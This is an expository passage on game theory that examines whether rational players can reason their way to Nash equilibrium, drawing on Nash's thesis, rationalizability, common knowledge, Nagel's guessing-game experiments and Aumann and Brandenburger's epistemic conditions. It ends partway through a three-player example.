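If each man expects the other to choose with these probabilities, both are indifferent between the stations. Neither gains by acting on the prediction, so it can remain true even though both believe it. The prediction that Holmes will go to Dover can't remain true in this way, because if Moriarty believes it and Holmes knows that he does, Holmes will get off at Canterbury.

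This property of the prediction does not guarantee that players will arrive at it by reasoning about each other. Whether they do depends on the game. Holmes and Moriarty's reasoning goes in a circle and never reaches the equilibrium, but in Cournot's example of the two springs, the reasoning does lead there. Each owner's best output is 4 minus half of the other's. If one owner starts by supposing that the other sells nothing, the successive best replies are 4, 2, 3, 2.5 and 2.75, and each step halves the distance to the equilibrium output of 8/3.

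In the coordination game, each player's chain of reasoning supports the assumption it started from. If Row supposes that Column will choose 1, Row should choose 1, and Column, foreseeing this, should choose 1 as well. Adding more steps does not change Row's answer. But if Column starts by supposing that Row will choose 2, the same reasoning leads Column to choose 2. The players then get nothing, and neither could have found the mistake by reasoning further.

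Giocoli concludes that Nash imposed a condition that the end point of the regress would have to meet, rather than solving the regress by following it to that point.

In zero-sum games, a player can also choose a strategy without predicting the opponent. If Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 0.6, his expected payoff is 40 whatever Holmes does. This gives him what Giocoli, following the game theorist Ken Binmore, calls a positive reason for his strategy. Outside zero-sum games, equilibrium strategies usually offer no such guarantee.

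### The argument in Nash's thesis

Nash did offer an argument that rational players would be in equilibrium. It comes near the end of his 1950 thesis, in a section called "Motivation and Interpretation" that he left out of the 1951 paper. The section gives two readings of equilibrium. One is about large populations of players who learn from experience, and the other is about a game that people play once. For the second, Nash asked what a "rational" prediction of rational play would be. In the passage that Kuhn and colleagues reproduce, he laid down three principles:

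- "a rational prediction should be unique";
- "the players should be able to deduce and make use of it";
- knowing what to expect of the others should not lead a player "to act out of conformity with the prediction".

Let the unique prediction be the profile $s$. Since the players can deduce $s$, each knows what the others will do and, being rational, chooses a best response. If a player's part in $s$ were not a best response, the player would depart from it, which would contradict the last principle. So every part of $s$ is a best response to the rest, and $s$ is an equilibrium. Eric van Damme, one of the speakers in the 1994 seminar, said that a theory of rational behaviour that prescribed anything else would be "self-destroying".

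Nash himself called this interpretation "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing" one. Each of its principles is open to question.

Many games, including the coordination game, have more than one equilibrium. Nash's argument allows for this if the equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that when the players pick their strategies from different equilibria, the result is still an equilibrium. Each player can then choose any equilibrium strategy without worrying about which equilibrium the others have in mind. Nash called the set of equilibria in such a game its solution. Equilibria are always interchangeable in two-person zero-sum games but not in the coordination game, which therefore has no solution by Nash's definition, and his argument makes no prediction about it. He remarked that there are sometimes good heuristic reasons for narrowing down the equilibria, but such reasons would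 have to come from outside the argument. *Rationality and Indeterminacy* treats this as the problem that dominated much of the history of game theory and led to the many attempts to improve on Nash's definition.

Nash pointed out that players would need to know the full structure of the game to deduce the prediction. Giocoli notes that the economists Martin Shubik and Leonid Hurwicz were already rejecting such demands on the players' intellects in 1952 and 1953. Even knowledge and intelligence are not enough, because Holmes and Moriarty know the game perfectly and can reason as far as they like, but neither has a premise about the other man from which to start.

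The economist Leif Johansen tried in 1982 to supply the missing premises. Hu and Kaneko (2026) examine his attempt in *Epistemological Bases for Nash and Rationalizability Theories of Prediction/Decision-Making in Games*. Johansen postulated that each player decides only on the basis of the available strategies and the payoffs, and assumes that the other is rational in the same way. He also postulated that each player can correctly predict the other's rational decision and maximises against that prediction. He claimed that in a game with a single equilibrium these postulates lead to it. Hu and Kaneko object that he never defined "rational", which describes a person in one postulate and a decision in another. A simpler difficulty is that players who predict each other correctly and choose best responses to their predictions are in equilibrium by definition. Johansen's result therefore depends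 almost entirely on correct prediction, which he assumed instead of deriving.

The principle that a prediction should still hold once the players know it is the most secure of the three, but it only rules out predictions. In the coordination game, it rules out the prediction that Row will choose 1 and Column will choose 2. It leaves three equilibria and gives no reason to expect any of them.

Some predictions that pass this test are still unreasonable. Suppose that Row moves first in the coordination game and Column sees the move. In one equilibrium, Column plans to choose 2 whatever Row does, so Row chooses 2. Neither gains by changing plans alone. But if Row did choose 1, Column would do better to choose 1 too, so Row has little reason to take Column's plan seriously. Van Damme used an example like this in the seminar. As Bonanno (1991) observed in *The Logic of Rational Play in Games of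 Perfect Information*, game theorists generally held that a rational solution, if one exists, must be an equilibrium, but not that every equilibrium is rational.

In the mixed equilibrium, Holmes is indifferent between the stations, so he has no reason to keep to his probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Van Damme therefore listed active randomisation among the argument's assumptions. He added that Harsanyi had shown how to drop this assumption by interpreting a player's probabilities as the other players' beliefs about what that player will do.

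### Could both players depart together?

The philosopher Mathias Risse reviewed the usual arguments for equilibrium play in 2000 and concluded that they "either fail entirely or have a very limited scope", as quoted in Frahm's *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict* (2016). One such argument assumes that players can work out each other's reasoning. Risse objects that an equilibrium discourages a player only from departing alone. Suppose that both players would gain if both departed, and that the first thinks it reasonable to depart if the second does. The second works this out and departs, knowing that the first will follow, so both abandon the equilibrium.

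This is persuasive in the coordination game. If both players expect to choose 2, each can see that both would be better off choosing 1, and that the other would gladly choose 1 if they both did. But both choosing 1 is also an equilibrium. The example therefore counts against the prediction that both will choose 2, but not against the claim that a rational prediction must be an equilibrium.

Risse's reasoning would threaten that claim only if it worked in a game like the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 5 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 1. Both defecting is the only equilibrium, and both players would gain if they both switched to cooperating. But if one switched, the other wouldn't follow, because when Column cooperates, Row gets 6 by defecting and 5 by cooperating.

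Frahm questions whether the players' choices are independent. In his model, a player may believe that the other player's choice will respond to their own. If Row believes that Column will do whatever Row does, Row expects a payoff of 5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, and so should cooperate. Frahm argues that it makes no sense to treat the others' strategies as fixed while a player is still deliberating, because nobody has decided yet.

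That seems to confuse two things, since Row may have no idea what Column will choose and still be sure that nothing Row does can affect it. If the players choose separately, Row needs some special reason to believe that Column will follow Row's lead, such as information that passes between them. Frahm's model shows what rational players would do if they had such beliefs, but it doesn't justify the beliefs.

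Frahm also cites the political scientist Steven Brams, who proposed in 1994 that players should consider all the moves and countermoves that a departure would set off. This is sensible advice when the players can move again, but it describes a game with more moves, and the definition of equilibrium applies to the players' complete plans for that game.

### What a public theory can recommend

Despite these objections, Nash's argument holds as a conditional statement. Suppose a book tells every player in a game exactly what to do, and all the players read and believe it. If its advice is not an equilibrium, at least one player will do better by ignoring it, so the players' belief in the book makes it false. An authoritative book can therefore recommend only equilibria. Van Damme found the same thought in an "indirect argument" of von Neumann and Morgenstern, who accepted its conclusion only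 for two-person zero-sum games. In *Strategic Equilibrium*, van Damme (1994) begins from a similar idea and calls an outcome self-enforcing if no player has an incentive to deviate once someone has recommended it.

The statement is true, but it applies only after the players have a common recommendation. Giocoli cites the economist David Kreps, who made the same point about agreements. If the players have agreed on how to play, only an equilibrium will hold without enforcement. That doesn't explain how they came to agree, or what they will do if they haven't. In the coordination game, one book could recommend choosing 1 and another choosing 2. Both would be consistent, but a reader of the first who played against a reader of the second would get nothing.

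A book could also be less definite. The statement that Holmes may get off at either station remains true after Moriarty reads it, so the argument applies only to theories that give each player a definite strategy.

### Predicting a set of choices

Hu and Kaneko examine Nash's argument when a prediction may leave several choices open. They consider two players who each choose a pure strategy once. Let $E_1$ be the set of strategies player 1 might choose and $E_2$ the set player 2 might choose. Each set is also the other player's prediction. Hu and Kaneko require every strategy in $E_1$ to be a best response to every strategy in $E_2$, and vice versa. They argue that a player who respects the other as an independent decision-maker can't presume to know which of the possible choices the other will make, and so must be ready for all of them.

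Applying the criterion leads to the regress, because player 1 has to work out what player 2 might do, which requires working out what player 2 thinks player 1 might do, and so on. Hu and Kaneko replace this endless series with a circular requirement that the two sets fit each other.

Hu and Kaneko first prove that two nonempty sets meet the criterion exactly when every pair of strategies drawn from them is an equilibrium. This follows almost immediately because each strategy in such a pair is a best response to the other. So if a game has pure equilibria and they are interchangeable, there is a largest pair of sets that meets the criterion, and it contains all the equilibrium strategies. Players who know the payoffs and accept the criterion can find these sets by a finite number of comparisons. For these games, Hu and Kaneko justify Nash's claim that players can deduce the prediction.

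If the equilibria are not interchangeable, there are several pairs that can't be enlarged, but no largest pair. The coordination game has two such pairs, one in which both players choose 1 and one in which both choose 2. The players can't settle which to use by reasoning. Hu and Kaneko see this as the limit of what players can work out from payoffs and logic, not as a failure of Nash's theory. They conclude that players then need something more, such as a social norm.

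Sometimes even pointing to a particular equilibrium is not enough, as in this game of theirs:

| | Column: 1 | Column: 2 | Column: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: 1** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Row: 3** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose both players learn that the equilibrium in which each chooses 1 is somehow special. Column may reason that Row will choose 1, which makes 1 and 2 equally good replies. Row may reason that Column will choose 1, which makes 1 and 3 equally good replies. If Column then picks 2 and Row picks 3, both get nothing. The same problem arises with all six equilibria of this game.

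The criterion doesn't help Holmes and Moriarty if they are restricted to pure strategies, because their game has no pure equilibrium and so no nonempty sets meet the criterion. Hu and Kaneko think their approach could accommodate mixed strategies if the players use a device such as a coin. They also leave a gap in the logic, because turning the regress into a circle blurs the difference between what a player decides and what the other player predicts. Keeping the two apart would require writing out each layer of belief separately, which nobody has yet done for Nash's theory.

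The argument depends mostly on the word "every" in the criterion. A less cautious player might accept a strategy that is a best response to some choice the other could reasonably make. If "some" replaces "every", the largest sets that meet the criterion consist of the rationalizable strategies. Every finite game has rationalizable strategies, and in the chase to Dover every strategy is rationalizable.

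## What common knowledge of rationality implies

Nash's argument assumed that players can deduce a unique prediction. A more modest assumption is that the players know the payoffs and are rational, and that both facts are common knowledge. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently worked out what this assumption implies. In most games it is not enough to justify equilibrium, though many people have thought it was.

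### Mutual knowledge and common knowledge

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone in the group knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows that, and so on without end.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) shows the difference with three diners, Cathy, Jennifer and Mark, who all have sauce on their faces from eating spareribs. Each can see the others' faces but not their own. Everyone knows that at least one face is messy, and everyone knows that everyone knows it. Cathy, for instance, can see that Jennifer is looking at Mark's messy face.

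The next level of knowledge fails because Cathy doesn't know that Jennifer knows that Mark knows that somebody is messy. As far as Cathy knows, her own face could be clean. Jennifer would then see only one messy face, Mark's, and could not rule out that her own was clean too. If both women's faces were clean, Mark would see no sauce and would not know that anybody was messy.

Now the cook announces that at least one face is messy, and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped their faces. All three diners already knew that at least one face was messy, yet at the third ring they all reach for a napkin. A single messy diner would have seen two clean faces and wiped at the first ring. Two messy diners would each have seen the other do nothing at the first ring, and wiped at the second. When nobody moves at the second ring, each of the three concludes that their own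 face is the third messy one. Without the announcement, even a single messy diner would have had no reason to act at the first ring, so the diners could not have made the later inferences.

The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969), and he found a way to define it without an endless list. He starts from some state of affairs $A$, such as the cook's public announcement. A fact $E$ is common knowledge if three conditions hold:

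- everyone has reason to believe that $A$ holds;
- $A$ gives everyone reason to believe that everyone has reason to believe that $A$ holds;
- $A$ gives everyone reason to believe $E$.

Lewis also assumes that the people share standards of reasoning and background information, and know that they do. Each person can then infer from $A$ that the others have reason to believe $A$ and, because the others reason the same way, that they have reason to believe $E$. Repeating this step gives each further level. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that for Lewis these levels are logical consequences of $A$, and that nobody has to think through them one by one. Lewis later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate, because his conditions do not guarantee that $E$ is true.

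Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to disagree*, defined common knowledge between two people as the endless list, and also gave an equivalent test that is easier to calculate with. One possible state of the world is reachable from another if a chain of steps connects them, where each step joins two states that some person cannot tell apart. $E$ is common knowledge in a state exactly when $E$ is true in every state reachable from it.

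Each of the three diners is either messy or clean, so there are eight possible states. Before the announcement, if all three are messy, Cathy cannot rule out the state where only she is clean. In that state, Jennifer could not rule out that she and Cathy are both clean, and if they were, Mark could not rule out that all three are clean. "Somebody is messy" is false in the all-clean state, so it is not common knowledge. The announcement rules out that state, and the sentence is true in the seven that remain.

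### Repeated deletion

To apply these definitions to games, call a player rational if the player's strategy is a best response to some conjecture, that is, to some probabilities for what the others will do. The conjecture may be wrong. Consider this game:

| | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Top** | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Row: Middle** | 0, 1 | 3, 2 |
| **Row: Bottom** | 1, 5 | 1, 0 |

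If Row expects Left with probability $y$, Top earns $3y$ and Middle earns $3(1-y)$. One of these is always at least 1.5, while Bottom earns 1, so a rational Row never chooses Bottom. Column does better with Left only if Column gives Bottom a probability above 1/6. If Column is rational and knows that Row is rational, Column gives Bottom zero probability and chooses Right. If Row knows both that Column is rational and that Column knows Row is rational, Row expects Right and chooses Middle. This leaves Middle and Right, the game's only equilibrium.

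Each round of deletion used one more level of knowledge about rationality. Common knowledge supplies every level, so it permits as many rounds as a game needs. In a two-player game, let $X_i^n$ be the strategies that player $i$ has left after $n$ rounds, and let $j$ be the other player. Zoble (2025), in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations*, writes the next round as

$$X_i^{n+1} = \{\, s \in X_i^n : s \text{ is a best response to some conjecture on } X_j^n \,\}.$$

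The strategies that survive every round are called rationalizable. Every finite game has some, because every conjecture has at least one best response.

Bernheim argued that these are exactly the strategies that the assumption allows. A player who chose a deleted strategy would need a conjecture that contradicts something the player knows. A surviving strategy is a best response to a conjecture about surviving strategies, each of which is a best response to another such conjecture, and so on forever. Every pure strategy that a player uses in some equilibrium also survives, because the others' equilibrium strategies justify it, but many rationalizable strategies belong to no equilibrium.

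In a finite two-player game, this procedure gives the same result as repeatedly deleting strictly dominated strategies. A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy, possibly mixed, does better whatever the opponent does. In the game above, mixing Top and Middle equally gives Row an expected payoff of 1.5 against either column, which is more than Bottom gives.

Pearce used an equilibrium to prove this equivalence. Suppose that Row's strategy $s$ is not a best response to any conjecture, and consider a zero-sum game in which Row's payoff is its advantage over $s$, meaning what Row earns minus what $s$ would have earned. This game has an equilibrium. Since $s$ is not a best response to Column's equilibrium strategy, Row's advantage in equilibrium is positive. Column's equilibrium strategy keeps that advantage as low as possible, so Row's equilibrium strategy has at least the same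 advantage against anything else Column does. It therefore strictly dominates $s$.

With three or more players, the two procedures can differ. Bernheim requires each player to treat the others' choices as independent of one another. This excludes some conjectures, so his procedure may delete strategies that are not strictly dominated.

### Beliefs about beliefs in infinite games

Later authors built explicit models of the beliefs that Bernheim and Pearce had reasoned about. In these models, each player has a type, which is a joint probability distribution over the other player's strategies and types. A type therefore contains a conjecture, a belief about the other player's conjecture, and so on. Zoble traces the result now called the fundamental theorem of epistemic game theory to Tan and Werlang, and to Brandenburger and Dekel. According to this theorem, a strategy in a finite game is rationalizable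 if and only if some type can rationally choose it while being certain that the other player is rational, that the other player is certain the first is rational, and so on.

Zoble also describes justifying a strategy as a contest between a defender and a challenger. The defender names a conjecture to which the strategy is a best response. The challenger picks any strategy that is possible under that conjecture, and the defender must justify it in the same way. The original strategy is rationalizable exactly when the defender can always continue.

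In a finite game, it is easy to combine the defender's answers into a type. With infinitely many strategies, the answers must fit together so that all the required probabilities exist. Itai Arieli proved the theorem for games with bounded, continuous payoffs, even if the strategies are unlimited, like the whole numbers. In December 2025, Zoble extended it to some games with discontinuous payoffs. He also proved that if the continuum hypothesis is true, some game has a rationalizable strategy that no type can justify, so the theorem fails for that game. The continuum hypothesis states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Whether the theorem holds for the most general games therefore depends on which axioms of set theory one accepts, but it holds for finite games regardless.

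### Rational players who miscoordinate

In matching pennies, Row wants the coins to match and Column wants them to differ. Neither player has a strategy that can be eliminated as irrational. Row can show heads if Row expects heads from Column. Column would show heads if Column expected tails from Row. Row would show tails if Row expected tails from Column, and Column would show tails if Column expected heads from Row, which returns to the start of the chain. All four outcomes are therefore consistent with common knowledge of rationality, and the assumption does not lead the players to the equilibrium, in which each shows heads with probability one half.

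In the coordination game, where the players get 2 each if both choose 1 and 1 each if both choose 2, both strategies also survive. Suppose that Row chooses 1 and Column chooses 2, so that both get nothing. Row's choice has this justification:

1. Row expects Column to choose 1.
2. Row believes that Column expects Row to choose 1.
3. Row believes that Column believes that Row expects Column to choose 1.

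The list continues this way forever. Column's justification is the same list with 2 in place of 1 and the names swapped. At every level, each player believes the other is choosing a best response. They are wrong only about what the other expects and will do.

Aumann's test shows that rationality can be common knowledge here. There are four states, one for each combination of choices. Each player knows their own choice and believes with probability 0.9 that the other has made the same one. Choosing 1 is rational if the probability that the other player chooses 1 is at least 1/3, and choosing 2 is rational if it is at most 1/3. A player who chooses 1 puts that probability at 0.9, and a player who chooses 2 puts it at 0.1, so both players are rational in all four states. Rationality is therefore common knowledge in every state, including the one in which Row chooses 1 and Column chooses 2.

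The problem does not depend on having several equilibria, or on having only a mixed one. Bernheim gave an example with a single equilibrium, in pure strategies. Without a fourth strategy for each player, which deletion removes, it looks like this:

| | Column: 1 | Column: 2 | Column: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: 1** | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| **Row: 2** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| **Row: 3** | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

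In the equilibrium both choose 2 and get 3 each. But Row's 1 is a best response to Column's 3, Column's 3 to Row's 3, Row's 3 to Column's 1, and Column's 1 to Row's 1, so all four strategies are rationalizable. Bernheim pointed out that if the players choose only 1 and 3 and outguess each other equally often, they average 3.5 each, more than in equilibrium. This requires some overconfidence, since a player who thought the opponent equally likely to choose 1 or 3 would choose 2 and expect 5.

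In all these games, the players do not know each other's conjectures. If Row learned that Column expected Row to choose 2 in the coordination game, Row would no longer expect Column to choose 1. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) includes knowledge of conjectures among its conditions for equilibrium. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) takes a different approach for zero-sum games.

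### Games that deletion solves

Common knowledge of rationality justifies equilibrium when repeatedly deleting strictly dominated strategies leaves each player with a single strategy. Each of these strategies must be a best response to the others, because players can expect each other to play only the strategies that remain. The prisoner's dilemma takes one round of deletion, since defecting strictly dominates cooperating for both players.

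Cournot's springs show how narrow this class of games can be. With two owners, each best reply in the sequence 4, 2, 3, 2.5 and so on sets a new upper or lower limit on what an owner might sell, and the limits converge to the equilibrium output.

With three owners, an owner's best output is 4 minus half of what the other two are expected to sell together, so the first round leaves outputs from 0 to 4. But the other two together may still sell anything from 0 to 8, and 0 is the best response to 8, so the second round deletes nothing. Every output from 0 to 4, the amount a monopolist would sell, is therefore rationalizable, although in the only equilibrium each owner sells 2. Bernheim proved that the same happens with any larger number of firms. He also found that a game in which best responses vary smoothly has a continuous range of rationalizable strategies if it has several equilibria, or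 if it has only one and repeated best responses do not always lead to it.

The best-known example of repeated deletion is a guessing game. In one version, each player names a number from 0 to 100 and pays a fine equal to the squared distance between that number and two thirds of the others' average. A player's best guess is then two thirds of the average they expect from the others. Nobody can expect an average above 100, so no rational player guesses more than 66.7. If everyone knows this, nobody guesses more than 44.4, and further rounds lower the limit to 29.6, 19.8 and 13.2. After twelve rounds it is below 1. Zero is the only number that survives every round, and everyone guessing zero is the only equilibrium.

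The argument is weaker for the usual version of the game, which has a single prize for the guess closest to two thirds of the average. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, notes that guesses above 66.7 are only weakly dominated, meaning that a guess of 66.7 never does worse and sometimes does better. Asheim and Dufwenberg point out that a weakly dominated strategy can still be rationalizable. This game is an example. If 14 other players all guess 91, two thirds of the average is about 61, and a guess of 90 wins the prize. A guess of 91 would win if the others all guessed 92. Since fractions are allowed, a player making any guess below 100 can expect the others to guess higher but still below 100, so every guess below 100 is rationalizable. To reach zero, players must also avoid weakly dominated strategies, and it must be common knowledge that they do.

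### How far people carry the reasoning

Nagel had groups of 15 to 18 people play the prize version for four rounds. The target was two thirds of the average in four groups, half the average in three, and four thirds of the average in three. After each round she wrote all the guesses, the average and the target on the blackboard. The winner of each round received 20 German marks (about 13 dollars at the time), and tied winners split the prize.

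In the first round, the average guess was 36.7 when the target was two thirds of the average and 27.1 when it was half. Nobody in these seven groups guessed zero, and only 6 percent guessed below 10. But few people guessed numbers that the first round of deletion would remove. With a target of two thirds, 10 percent guessed above 67.

The guesses clustered around the numbers people would reach by starting from 50 and taking one or two steps, as in the level-k model. A level-0 player guesses at random, or picks 50 because it stands out. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is at level 0 and guesses two thirds of 50, or 33. A level-2 player assumes everyone else is at level 1 and guesses 22, and a level-3 player guesses 15. With targets of one half and two thirds, almost half of the guesses were close to the level-1 or level-2 number, and at most 10 percent were at level 3 or beyond. Starting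 from 100, as deletion does, fits the results less well. When the target was four thirds of the average, every step from 100 would lead back to 100, but the first-round guesses had a median of 66, near the level-1 guess of 67.

Bernheim had anticipated part of this. He proved that strategies passing enough levels of checking are almost rationalizable, but he doubted that people would check that many levels in practice.

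A person who guesses 22 may be unable to reason further, or may be able to but doubt that the others will. In Nagel's groups, this doubt was justified. The best first-round guess with a target of two thirds was about 25, so level-2 players did well, and a player who reasoned all the way to zero would have lost. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by keeping the game the same and changing what people believe about their opponents. Someone who guesses lower against opponents they consider more sophisticated had not reached the limit of their ability before. Agranov, Potamites, Schotter and Tergiman studied how beliefs relate to levels of reasoning in a 2012 experiment, *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*.

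Over the four rounds, guesses fell in every group with a target below the average. These were the median guesses in the four groups that aimed at two thirds:

| Round | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 35 | 28 | 33 |
| 2 | 29 | 17 | 18 | 20 |
| 3 | 14 | 9 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 | 8 | 8 |

Nagel found little sign that people were reasoning more deeply as their guesses fell, even though the fall looks like progress through the rounds of deletion. She counted steps again, starting from the previous round's average instead of 50, and two steps remained the most common depth in every round. The less sophisticated players did catch up. The share of guesses at two or more steps rose from about 51 percent in the second round to 81 percent in the fourth, but few went beyond three steps. The guesses fell mainly because each round began from a lower average.

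Nagel proposed a simpler explanation, in which players correct their mistakes from the last round. A player whose last guess was too high relative to the average of the round before it guesses lower relative to the new average, and a player whose guess was too low does the opposite. On average across the groups, 73 percent of the changes by players who had not won went in the direction this rule predicts. The groups that aimed at four thirds of the average also moved towards an equilibrium. In their game, everyone guessing 0 and everyone guessing 100 are both equilibria, and no guess is dominated. Their first guesses averaged 60, and by the fourth round 68 percent of the players guessed 100.

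## What players must know about each other to be in equilibrium

Rational players can miss an equilibrium because they are wrong about what the others expect. In 1995, Aumann and Brandenburger worked out how much players would have to know about each other to rule this out. Their theorems treat a mixed strategy as a belief rather than as deliberate randomizing with dice or coins, an interpretation that grew out of an old puzzle about mixed equilibria.

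### Why an indifferent player would randomise

In the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game, both choices give Row the same expected payoff, so Row has no reason to randomise. If Row did randomise, it would be odd to pick the one probability that keeps Column indifferent, since Row gains nothing from Column's indifference.

Harsanyi proposed a solution in 1973. The payoffs in a table leave out small inclinations that each player feels and the other can't see. Suppose that choosing 1 brings each player a private bonus $b$, which may be negative. All values between −0.1 and 0.1 are equally likely, and one player's bonus is independent of the other's. If Row expects Column to choose 2 with probability $\pi$, then choosing 1 instead of 2 gains Row

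$$2(1-\pi) - \pi + b = 2 - 3\pi + b.$$

Row therefore chooses 1 when $b$ is above $3\pi - 2$, and otherwise chooses 2. If Column follows the same rule, the probability that a player's bonus falls below the cut-off must itself equal $\pi$:

$$\frac{(3\pi - 2) + 0.1}{0.2} = \pi.$$

This gives $\pi = 19/28$, or about 0.679, and a cut-off of about 0.036. Neither player randomizes, and only a player whose bonus is exactly at the cut-off is indifferent. Each player's choice still looks random to the other, who can't see the bonus. If the bonus lies between −0.01 and 0.01, $\pi$ is about 0.668, and $\pi$ approaches the equilibrium probability of 2/3 as the range shrinks to zero.

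Harsanyi proved that in almost all finite games, every equilibrium, pure or mixed, is the limit of equilibria in which players have slight private inclinations toward some actions and almost always strictly prefer what they do. Economists call this argument purification. It requires the players' inclinations to be independent of each other, and it can fail in games with several moves.

Purification explains how a choice can look random when nobody randomises, but it assumes that each player knows the other's cut-off. If Row thought that Column was equally likely to choose 1 or 2, Row would choose 1 whatever the bonus. Purification does not explain why players would have the right beliefs.

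### Equilibrium as a property of beliefs

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, theorists still disagree about whether a mixed strategy describes a player who actually randomises or the opponents' uncertainty about what that player will do. Aumann and Brandenburger adopt the second reading, in which each player makes a definite choice and the mixture is the other player's conjecture about it. In a two-player game, an equilibrium is then a pair of conjectures such that every strategy Column thinks Row might choose is a best response to Row's conjecture about Column, and the same holds with the players exchanged.

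On this reading, Holmes and Moriarty are in equilibrium if Moriarty thinks Holmes will go to Dover with probability 0.4 and Holmes thinks Moriarty will go there with probability 0.6. It doesn't matter where either man gets off. Equilibrium is therefore a weaker claim about behaviour than it may seem. Two players who hold the mixed conjectures in the coordination game can rationally choose 1 and 2 and get nothing, although their beliefs are in equilibrium.

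### Knowing what the others will do

The simplest of the three results is about choices rather than conjectures. If each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, their choices are an equilibrium. This follows directly from the definition of equilibrium.

Players can be in equilibrium without knowing that the others are rational or that the others know their choices. Aumann and Brandenburger illustrate this with the coordination game. In their model, a player's type determines their choice, payoffs and beliefs, and to "know" something means to give it probability 1. Row and Column each have three types, one that chooses 1 and two that choose 2. The table shows the probability of each pair of types before the players learn their own types.

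| | Column chooses 1 | Column chooses 2, unsure | Column chooses 2, sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses 1** | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| **Row chooses 2, unsure** | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| **Row chooses 2, sure** | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Suppose both players are of the sure type, in the bottom right cell. Row knows that Column will choose 2, because both types Row considers possible choose 2. Column knows the same about Row. Each therefore does best to choose 2, and they are in equilibrium.

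But Row thinks there is a 1/2 chance that Column is of the unsure type. That type believes Row is equally likely to choose 1 or 2, and chooses 2 anyway, for an expected payoff of 1/2 instead of 1. So Row thinks there is a 1/2 chance that Column is irrational, and Column thinks the same of Row. They are still in equilibrium because each player responds only to what the other does.

### Two players who know each other's conjectures

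Players seldom know each other's choices before making their own. The second theorem instead requires them to know each other's conjectures. If two players have mutual knowledge of the payoffs, their rationality and their conjectures, then the conjectures form an equilibrium.

To prove this, let $\phi$ be Row's conjecture about Column and $\psi$ be Column's conjecture about Row. Take any strategy $a$ that Column thinks Row might choose, so that $\psi(a) > 0$. Column assigns probability 1 to Row being rational, to Row having the payoffs in the table, and to Row's conjecture being $\phi$. An event with positive probability must be compatible with events that have probability 1, so in some possible state Row chooses $a$, is rational, has those payoffs and holds $\phi$. Therefore $a$ is a best response to $\phi$. In the same way, every strategy with positive probability in $\phi$ is a best response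 to $\psi$. By Nash's test, $(\psi, \phi)$ is an equilibrium.

This argument does not assume common knowledge, which surprised people. Tan and Werlang had reached the same conclusion in 1988 by assuming common knowledge of all three. Aumann and Brandenburger list more than a dozen works that tie equilibrium to common knowledge, including two of their own. They also withdraw the view that the model itself must be common knowledge.

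If players are rational but don't know that about each other, their conjectures may not be an equilibrium, even when each knows what the other expects. Suppose that Row in the coordination game expects Column to choose 1, while Column expects Row to choose 2, and both know these conjectures. Each rationally matches the choice they expect, so Row chooses 1 and Column chooses 2. Row knows that Column expects 2 and yet predicts that Column will choose 1, so Row must think that Column is irrational. Column must think the same of Row. Both are rational, but their conjectures are not an equilibrium.

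In the appendix to another version of the paper, Aumann and Brandenburger note that the players need not be rational themselves, as long as each is certain that the others are. That certainty can be mistaken, so the players' conjectures can be in equilibrium even if every player is irrational.

### Three or more players

With three players, two may have different conjectures about the third, so it's unclear whose conjecture should count as the third player's mixed strategy. A player may also believe that the other two players' choices are correlated, but in an equilibrium they are independent. Aumann and Brandenburger deal with both problems by strengthening the assumptions.

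The theorem assumes that the players have a common prior, meaning that their beliefs differ only because their information does, as if everyone had started with the same probabilities for all the states and then learned different things. If the players also have mutual knowledge of the payoffs and of their rationality, and common knowledge of their conjectures, then for each player, all the others hold the same conjecture about what that player will do, and these shared conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

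The proof begins with the states in which the conjectures are common knowledge. Let $Q(a)$ be the probability that the common prior gives to the profile $a$ of pure strategies, given that one of these states holds. Write $a_i$ for player $i$'s part of $a$ and $a_{-i}$ for the rest. Player $i$ has the same conjecture $\phi_i$ about the others in all of these states, whatever $i$ chooses in them. Since that conjecture comes from the common prior,

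$$Q(a) = Q(a_i)\,\phi_i(a_{-i}).$$

Adding this up over all of player $i$'s strategies gives $\phi_i(a_{-i}) = Q(a_{-i})$. Every player's conjecture is thus a part of the same distribution $Q$, so any two players agree about a third. The equation also makes each player's choice independent of all the others' choices, and $Q$ is therefore a product:

$$Q(a) = \sigma_1(a_1)\,\sigma_2(a_2)\cdots\sigma_n(a_n).$$

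Player $j$'s conjecture is the product of the other players' mixed strategies $\sigma_i$. The proof now uses rationality for the first time and finishes with the same argument as for two players. Every pure strategy with positive probability in $\sigma_j$ is a best response to $j$'s conjecture, and so to the other players' mixed strategies.

### What goes wrong with less

Aumann and Brandenburger use one game to show why they need both extra assumptions. Row and Column play matching pennies while a third player, Matt, chooses West or East. East pays Matt 2 for certain. West pays him 3 if the coins match and nothing if they differ. Matt's choice doesn't affect the others. In the only equilibrium, Row and Column each show heads with probability 1/2. West would therefore pay Matt 1.5 on average, so he chooses East.

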